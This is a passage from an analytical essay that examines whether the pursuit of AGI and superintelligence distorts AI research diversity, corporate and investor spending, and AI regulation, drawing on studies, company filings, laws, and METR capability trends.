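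Diversity can mean several things, so they used three kinds of measure. One reflects only how evenly papers are spread across topics. The Weitzman measure reflects only how different the topics are. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of papers by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Suppose a field has two topics, 0.8 apart, with half the papers each. Counting the pair in both directions, its Rao–Stirling diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If one topic grows to 90 per cent of the papers, it drops to 0.14, while the Weitzman measure stays the same because both topics still exist.

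Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though the field was growing so fast that 60 per cent of the AI papers in their collection dated from after 2018. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on kinds of deep learning that need a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and applications in areas such as health.

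This is better evidence that research is narrowing than that the pursuit of AGI is to blame. The data stop more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer companies talked about AGI. Klinger and colleagues explain the pattern without referring to AGI. A method that does well attracts chips, software and trained people, which make it more attractive. A researcher who keeps working on an alternative bears the burden, while the whole field shares the benefit. Companies also have reason to prefer whatever makes money soonest. The comparison with universities can't separate these causes from the effect of a company's stated goal, and researchers who already liked deep learning may have taken jobs at companies because they had the computers.

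Later work shows companies' influence growing. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. In a study of 41.3 million natural science papers, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, while the range of topics under study shrank by almost 5 per cent. This narrowing is in the sciences that use AI, and the most natural explanation is that scientists move towards questions with plenty of data, which could happen even if nobody were aiming at AGI.

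### The argument from general methods

Concentration might be what the field needs. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computing power are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress stalled, and programs that relied on large-scale search or learning overtook theirs. If Sutton is right, a funder who spreads money evenly over many approaches will spend most of it on ones that will be overtaken.

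Recent results have favoured him. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems designed for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. A year later, a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model reached gold, though Google had given it extra training in mathematics. By contrast, 61.8 per cent of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions about reasoning had expected at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

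The most striking case from 2026 is the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents reportedly produced. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so outsiders need not trust the agents, though they must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about. Mathematics suits AI unusually well in this respect, because a biologist has no program that can check whether a drug works. The general models did best when paired with proof checkers, which come from research on formal logic, a field AAAI describes as considerably less in vogue than generative AI.

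Sutton's bitter lesson is about general methods, and it supports the argument for AGI only if it also applies to general systems. AlphaFold learned from data, as Sutton recommends, but it only predicts the structures of proteins. That work won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A laboratory can therefore accept the bitter lesson and still set goals for individual diseases. Evidence for general systems would show that skill in one field carries over to others, so that a single model does better than many separate ones for the same money. The Olympiad results point that way, but they come from only one competition, which is a small sample.

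The lesson is also much easier to apply in hindsight. A funder in 2000 who backed whichever method was winning would not have chosen neural networks, which most AI researchers then considered a dead end. Research on them survived partly because a Canadian research institute supported a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton from 2004. In 2012, Hinton and two students trained a network on two gaming chips and cut the error rate in a major image-recognition contest to about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. Sutton's own examples depended on somebody ignoring the consensus. In a 2025 submission to the US government, AAAI draws on this history to ask that funding for basic research support many approaches, not only the most popular.

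### Telling a productive concentration from a harmful one

Hinton's group needed very little money, which suggests that a field can concentrate most of its effort on one approach without much harm as long as some researchers keep working on the alternatives. An alternative's share of papers is a poor guide to whether this is happening. If a field publishes 5,000 papers a year and a fifth of them concern symbolic methods, there are 1,000 such papers. If the field then grows to 50,000 papers and the share falls to 4 per cent, the number doubles to 2,000. It would be more worrying if fewer groups worked on symbolic methods, or if those groups could no longer get enough computing power to test their ideas at a useful scale.

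Funders could also run fairer contests. Comparing a language model that cost a billion dollars with a rival method that cost a million mainly shows the effect of spending more. A public funder could give several approaches to one problem, such as predicting floods, the same budget for five years and agree on the measure of success in advance. If the general approach kept winning, concentrating on it would look sensible. Defenders of large models would reasonably object that the contest would miss any approach that works only at enormous scale, so the funder should also check whether each method's results were still improving when the money ran out.

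Even good evidence of harm would not show that the goal had caused it. To test that, researchers would have to compare companies that adopted the goal with similar companies that did not. Meta and Microsoft both set up superintelligence teams in 2025, so researchers could repeat Klinger and colleagues' analysis on the two companies' papers from before and after, and on papers from large technology companies that announced no such team. If the topics narrowed only at Meta and Microsoft, the critics would have direct evidence that the goal matters. If they narrowed at the same rate everywhere, the likelier causes would be the success of large models and the money to be made from them. Companies may also have stopped publishing their most valuable work, so researchers would also need hiring records and computing budgets, which outsiders seldom see.

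## Whether the goal or the revenue explains the money

The critics' charge of distortion matters most for money, because data centres cost far more than research papers. They claim that investors and governments spend as they do because they believe in superintelligence, and would spend much less if they stopped. O'Sullivan argues that money follows the prophecy and leaves the alternatives short of funds. The rival explanation is that customers pay for what AI systems already do, and investors are financing a business whose sales have grown very fast. Both explanations can be partly true.

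### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives the most detailed account of how belief could attract money. He writes mainly about AGI, though his examples include predictions of superintelligence. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and usually ends in disappointment once people find out what it can do. What he calls "deep hype" lasts longer because it rests on promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, which almost nobody can check now.

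Uncertainty sustains the promise of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty, four of which concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A company that promises a new kind of insulin is in trouble if the insulin doesn't work, but one that promises AGI can move the date, change the definition or talk about a different use.

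The promise also has to seem real enough to invest in. Belsunces Gonçalves says "sociotechnical fictions" make it seem so. These are imagined technologies presented with the authority of science, as when a technical paper or a chief executive's blog describes AGI as if it were nearly finished.

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies hoping a few will grow enormously, then supply the money. In his account, they speculate in four ways. They imagine markets that don't exist yet, fund unprofitable companies, bet on machines nobody has built, and present some of these bets as a duty to protect humanity. They also encourage founders to make exaggerated promises, which attract money and then look more credible because of it. His main example is OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, a record for a private technology company.

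Belsunces Gonçalves calls his paper theoretical and bases it on statements and documents from industry leaders. These show what investors were told, but not why they invested. To measure the effect of the promises, he would need something like the memos in which investors justified their decisions, or a comparison of companies with similar sales but different promises. Some of his examples are also easier to check than his theory suggests. Shane Legg said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026. One such forecast proves little whether it turns out right or wrong, but anyone can score a few dozen of them for accuracy.

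### What the companies spend and earn

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' guidance for the whole year totals $720 billion to $740 billion. The quarterly figures come from the companies, are unaudited, and include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

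Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a *Financial Times* figure of $207 billion for the quarter's capital spending by Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. After that spending, Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, while the other three were together about $45 billion short. This implies that the four businesses brought in roughly $180 billion in cash, enough to cover 87 per cent of the spending. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America analyst's forecast of up to $1,163 billion in spending and a shortfall of about $163 billion, so cash would cover nearly the same proportion.

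These companies can therefore pay for most of the data centre construction from what they already earn. But most of those earnings come from advertising, shopping and older software, so they don't show that AI customers are paying for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are a better test because they sell little except AI. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Auditors must check the annual figures in such a filing, but not the quarterly ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the annual figures, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) adds the third quarter. OpenAI's filing is confidential, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, so its figures come from leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited statement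 for 2025 as "reported, not filed". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats press reports of what OpenAI told investors about the third quarter.

| | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | 36% | audited, published |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% | company-stated, unaudited |
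| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% | audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $21 billion | about 48% | press reports of an investor presentation |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) explains that $94 billion of this loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, not money the company spent.

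The rival explanation therefore fits Anthropic's current operations well. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of the company's customers pay by usage, and that more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. A firm that uses Claude to write code is paying for the code, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. However, five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue, which weakens this evidence. If some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, part of the demand also depends on the boom.

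### How much rests on growth

Present revenue explains much less of what the two companies have promised to spend. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, $68 billion, though it also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The whole commitment equals about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

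OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its finance chief said publicly that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, and unnamed sources said it was no higher two months later. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put it near $70 billion in September. Four years at $50 billion would bring in $200 billion, which would cover 27 per cent of the commitment if OpenAI spent all of it on computing. The other $550 billion has to come from growth or from investors, who have already helped to put more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

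Growth alone would be enough if revenue rose by a little over 60 per cent a year, to about $330 billion in 2030. OpenAI would need to grow faster than that, because it also has to pay its staff. But a company can earn that much without superintelligence, as Google's parent company did in 2024, when it took in $350 billion, mostly from advertising. OpenAI could reach $330 billion if employers paid $1,100 a year for a good AI assistant for each of 300 million office workers. An investor can judge how likely that is without having any opinion about superintelligence.

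Belief in superintelligence can still be part of the price. For example, an investor might think that ordinary products would make OpenAI worth $800 billion, and that superintelligence would make it worth $10 trillion. If she gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance, she should value the company at

0.95 × $800 billion + 0.05 × $10,000 billion = $1,260 billion,

which is close to the $1,250 billion at which investors valued it in its latest financing. More than a third of her price would then depend on something she thinks will probably not happen. Another investor could reach the same figure from office assistants alone, so the price can't show which of them is typical.

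Changes in price are more informative, and in three cases investors were evidently watching sales and cash. If deep hype protected companies from having to show results, one disappointing quarter should do them little harm. But in autumn 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 13 per cent of its market value after reporting heavy spending and slower growth in its search business. Expectations of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of the company disclosing some financial details, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI had to accept a smaller funding round at a lower valuation than it wanted.

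The critics' claim that the goal of superintelligence explains the spending is more plausible for Meta than for Amazon. Amazon plans to spend the most of the four companies, about $220 billion in 2026, but that is around 30 per cent of its 2025 revenue, and its cloud business, which rents computers to other firms, grew by 39 per cent. Meta plans to spend about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue and has no comparable cloud business. It also aims at superintelligence more openly than the other three, though it can reply that AI improves its advertising.

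Safe Superintelligence shows how much money the promise of superintelligence can raise without sales. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. Some of that money was surely a bet on its well-known founders. The $3 billion is also less than two days of the four large companies' capital spending in late 2026.

At Anthropic the goal is harder to separate from the growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor who accepts that plan is relying on something close to Good's mechanism. She doesn't have to expect it to lead to superintelligence, since AI that doubled the speed of its own development would already be worth a great deal.

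Some investors have a motive that neither explanation covers, because they also sell to the companies they invest in. Seven companies that supply chips or cloud computing, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026). Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which also owns part of it. Such suppliers get some of their investment back as sales, so they can profit from the boom even if they doubt that superintelligence will ever exist.

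The evidence about governments is thinner. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed in January 2025, but its backers said private companies would pay for it. Donovan argues that the supposed urgency of superintelligence, often presented as a matter of national security, helps governments overcome the usual objections to cutting education, clean energy and climate monitoring. He also thinks that those who want such cuts have a political project of their own. If he is right, superintelligence may be their excuse, and they would look for another if it stopped working.

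### The AGI clause

The goal became part of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the partnership that followed one of the most consequential in the industry. Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The exclusion was meant to stop one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to use for everyone's benefit.

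The clause fits poorly with the claim that belief in AGI attracted the money. Microsoft agreed to lose access to the technology just when it would become most valuable. It is unlikely to have agreed to this if it was paying for AGI, unless it expected to renegotiate. It more likely expected to earn enough from earlier systems to justify the investment.

The leaked $100 billion test for AGI reportedly came from a later agreement, in 2023. OpenAI would pass it when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. Belsunces Gonçalves takes this as a sign that the economic case for AGI rests more on financial speculation than on proven abilities. The test is a bad measure of intelligence, because a mediocre chatbot could pass with enough advertising, while a machine that did every job in the world for free would fail. It made more sense as a contract term, because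 investors would get their returns before Microsoft lost its licence.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their partnership. An independent expert panel would have to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Reaching AGI would still affect payments between the companies, since OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

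Six months later they removed the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030. OpenAI (2026) said that the new agreement gave both companies "greater predictability". Both companies know a great deal about AGI and may want it as much as before, but they decided to tie billions of dollars to fixed dates rather than to whether anyone had built it.

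### Philanthropic money

Critics also object to donations for AI safety, because warnings about superintelligence, like promises of it, can spread the idea. Like O'Sullivan, Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that predictions of catastrophe help the makers of AI pose as its guardians, and he counts such predictions as part of deep hype. He mentions the Future of Life Institute, which Elon Musk helped fund and which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

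Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Its largest donation, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, whom Belsunces Gonçalves places on the opposite side of the debate, among the sceptics of regulation. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given roughly $330 million to AI safety by 2023. These donations total about $1 billion, an amount the four large technology companies spent on buildings and equipment every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Even if total safety donations were ten times larger, they would cover less than five days of that spending.

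Gebru says effective altruists gave Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, but the largest such sum, $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an investment. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion.

Small sums can matter if they come early. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was worth $30 million over three years, when OpenAI was spending about that much in one year, and it came with a board seat. Donors also paid for research posts, conferences and training programmes through which many people first took superintelligence seriously. The critics may well be right that this money spread the idea, and some of those people went on to work at the companies. But donors can't be financing the present boom. To show that they helped start it, a critic would need to find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised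 their first large sums without the donors.

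## Whether the goal distorts regulation

A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings a year, and a regulator with thirty investigators can open only so many cases. Critics argue that talk of superintelligence uses up some of this capacity at the expense of people whom AI already harms. They also argue that developers who warn about superintelligence gain authority over the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

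### The distraction argument

1. Lawmakers and regulators have limited time, staff and political capital.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes a share of them.
3. So officials do less about present harms, such as surveillance, biased decisions and algorithmic management, in which software sets and monitors people's work.
4. The present harms deserve that attention more.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gave an early version of this argument for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He accepted that policymakers could in theory deal with both kinds of problem, but thought that in practice they would have to choose. One of his examples was the voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI developers, which covered only models more powerful than any then available and included little about the reliability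 of products already on sale. Another was Altman's testimony to Congress that year, in which he proposed licences for future models and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) developed the argument in *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute. In the first chapter, *AI's False Gods*, they say that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's climate impact by arguing that people are bad at coordinating on climate change and AGI has a better chance of fixing it. Like O'Sullivan, they object to the authority that technical experts gain, but they focus on authority over people such as nurses and parents.

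The hope and the fear in these examples should affect legislation differently. A legislator who shares Schmidt's hope has a reason not to regulate AI, while one who fears extinction has a reason to regulate it, though perhaps not the products that worry O'Shaughnessy. Many people who warn of extinction also oppose building superintelligence, so any distraction their warnings cause is at most an indirect effect of the companies' goal.

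The first two premises are fairly safe to accept. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists signs that concern about extinction had reached governments, including Britain's 2023 AI summit and SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But the amount of attention AI receives can grow. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that American states had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Warnings about superintelligence may have led legislators to work on AI when they would otherwise have worked on roads or schools.

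Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make this reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and call the claims behind the distraction argument largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They reconstruct the argument from claims about hype, executives' dominance of the debate and politicians' focus on future AI. Refuting those claims does not refute the simpler argument that time is scarce. They also concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do little to prevent extinction.

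### What headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a psychological version of the third premise. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

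Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
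| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for the number of tests.

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about more outcomes, did not reproduce it. Judging by the reported P value, its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

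This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. Survey participants can rate every risk as serious, while a committee chair with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to the chair's problem, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, donors and government departments for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutional agendas and funding are affected.

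British institutions provide some evidence. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute. A year later the government gave existing regulators £10 million to improve their understanding of AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These decisions are close to what the critics predict, although the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. The regulators also had their ordinary budgets, and nobody knows whether they would have received the £100 million if the taskforce had not existed.

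By then Parliament had heard the critics' argument, and a House of Lords committee had warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

### What recent laws cover

Recent AI laws in the European Union, California and New York contain a good deal about hiring, credit or policing, which suggests that superintelligence has not crowded out every other concern.

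| | Rules for the most capable models | Rules for present uses |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, since February 2025; duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, from December 2027 |
| California | SB 53, on catastrophic risk, since January 2026 | Rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems, since October 2025; privacy rules on automated decisions, from January 2027 |
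| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York City's bias audits for hiring software, since July 2023; a state law on disclosing personalised pricing, since November 2025 |

The EU's AI Act has 44 articles on high-risk systems and six on general-purpose models. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later, mostly after ChatGPT appeared. Concern about powerful models therefore led legislators to add rules to the Act without removing the older parts.

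The frontier laws are not really about superintelligence either. SB 53 covers, among other things, models that help people make weapons capable of mass casualties. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes four American senators with a similar worry about biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A model could give this kind of help even if it were far worse than the best humans in most fields.

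The EU's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the proposal went far beyond the technical changes it was supposed to contain. Rules for general-purpose models were already in force by then, so people waiting for protection from biased hiring software might well feel that they had been given lower priority.

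But the Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and companies' need for simpler rules. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI-generated intimate images, a present harm. Those who worry most about powerful models also have complaints. According to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

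In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Critics could cite these decisions as a clear example of the goal distorting regulation. However, Newsom objected that SB 7 was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, partly because it might hold back California's AI industry, but signed several bills on deepfakes.

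The cost to business explains the outcomes in both years better than distraction does. SB 53 affects a handful of companies, while SB 7 would have affected almost every large employer in the state. Newsom may still have found it easier to veto SB 7 because he had just signed an AI law he could point to. If so, SB 53 did some harm to workers, but his veto message does not show that this happened.

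Laws can also be weak in practice for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. New York City passed its law on hiring software in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published bias audits from 18. The law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and most of those checked apparently decided that it didn't.

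This comparison shows that legislatures can pass both kinds of law, but not what they would have passed if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. The states that regulate frontier models may simply regulate more of everything. A better test would follow several legislatures over time, recording committee hours and regulators' staff as well as statutes, to see whether work on present harms fell after frontier bills arrived. Enthusiasm for AI may be a bigger obstacle to regulating surveillance than fear of extinction is. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 published reports by state AI committees and found that the committees consistently emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which they discussed only briefly.

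### Who advises on the rules

The critics' second argument is about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition would include a farmers' union winning a subsidy. The critics usually use the term more narrowly, for a regulator that comes to serve the industry at the public's expense.

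Regulatory capture can happen without bribes, because officials who know that they don't understand a technology ask people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the companies. ITWeb points out that companies can shape regulation by influencing which risks receive attention, without writing every rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of capture, and 15 of them mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they fit well with Altman's hearing, where an industry witness steered the discussion towards models that did not exist.

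Developers disagree about regulation, which makes it harder to show that warnings about superintelligence produce the rules they want. Altman asked Congress for licensing in May 2023, while OpenAI was lobbying European officials not to classify general-purpose models as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a year later the company endorsed SB 53.

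Political donors are divided in the same way. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund opposes state AI laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, and ALLAI's *Open Letter* urged the Commission's president to resist last-minute attacks on the code.

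Much of this lobbying is an attempt to influence regulation for private benefit, so the worry about capture is reasonable. But the companies that fought these laws mostly talked about innovation, costs and competition with China. They had little reason to talk about catastrophe, because that was the argument for the laws.

Licensing best fits the critics' account. A $5 million licence would be a nuisance for OpenAI but could put a small rival out of business, and O'Shaughnessy warned that licensing would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete. By contrast, SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But it also gives those developers considerable authority, because they write their own safety frameworks and are penalised if they break their own promises, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising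 little.

Capture can also be an argument for having no regulator at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly on this ground. It adds that doctors, lawyers and teachers whose incomes AI threatens could try to bend a regulator to their interests, as AI companies could. Critics who want strict rules therefore need to say where officials should get independent advice. One answer is to employ specialists who can test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose budget is some of the best evidence for the distraction argument, does this and so is a partial remedy for capture, though it still needs the companies to give it access.

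### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the EU's annual budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, AI had seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU allocates 90 per cent of its money in advance.

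After a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that the scientists asked her in November to withdraw the claim. In their letter, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the three men's remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also warned that relying on executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate their companies, according to The National (2025).

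A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said only that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This is a sensible reason for a flexible budget, but von der Leyen had said "we expect". Her argument didn't need the forecast, since in the same passage she asked for flexibility to deal with floods and storms without predicting when the next one would come.

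Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the letter's supporters, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such forecasts have affected policy. They point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says that the next frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". That is more worrying than a line in a speech, because the plan also proposes very large computing centres, and the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The expectation of AGI may have helped to justify the expansion, though European governments also want to depend less on American cloud companies. Their other example, the Commission's in-house chatbot, costs about €7 million over three years and could be worth having for drafting and summarising alone.

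The forecast has held up better than the letter's signatories might have expected. AI systems were doing original mathematics by autumn 2026, so the claim that AI would "approach human reasoning" was at least arguable, though the phrase is too vague to settle the matter. The complaint about von der Leyen's sources still stands, because Huang sells the chips, and Amodei and Altman sell the models. She could have used the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of independent experts had published in the January before her speech, with advisers from thirty countries and the EU. She would then have had to tell the conference that experts disagreed widely about the pace of progress, but that disagreement would have been a better argument for a flexible budget than a predicted date.

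## The reply that superintelligence is a forecast and not an aspiration

The defenders' reply depends mainly on the premise that ordinary work on AI will probably lead to superintelligence, whether or not anyone aims at it. The usual argument for that premise goes like this:

1. AI's capabilities are rising on trends that people can measure.
2. Each improvement pays for itself, so someone will fund the next one for ordinary reasons.
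3. No known barrier stops the trend at the human level.
4. So people can foresee superintelligence even if nobody aims at it.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that such forecasts combine a claim about direction with claims about speed and scale. The four steps above concern only direction. Governments also need to know the speed, because they would have to prepare very differently for superintelligence in 2030 than in 2090.

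### The measured trends

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software and research tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has an even chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated horizons of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

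The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. The table extends three of METR's January trends from Opus 4.6 to tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

| Trend in models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | late 2027 |

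The choice of starting year alone moves the date by more than two years. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show the limit of its abilities. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long people would need for the rest.

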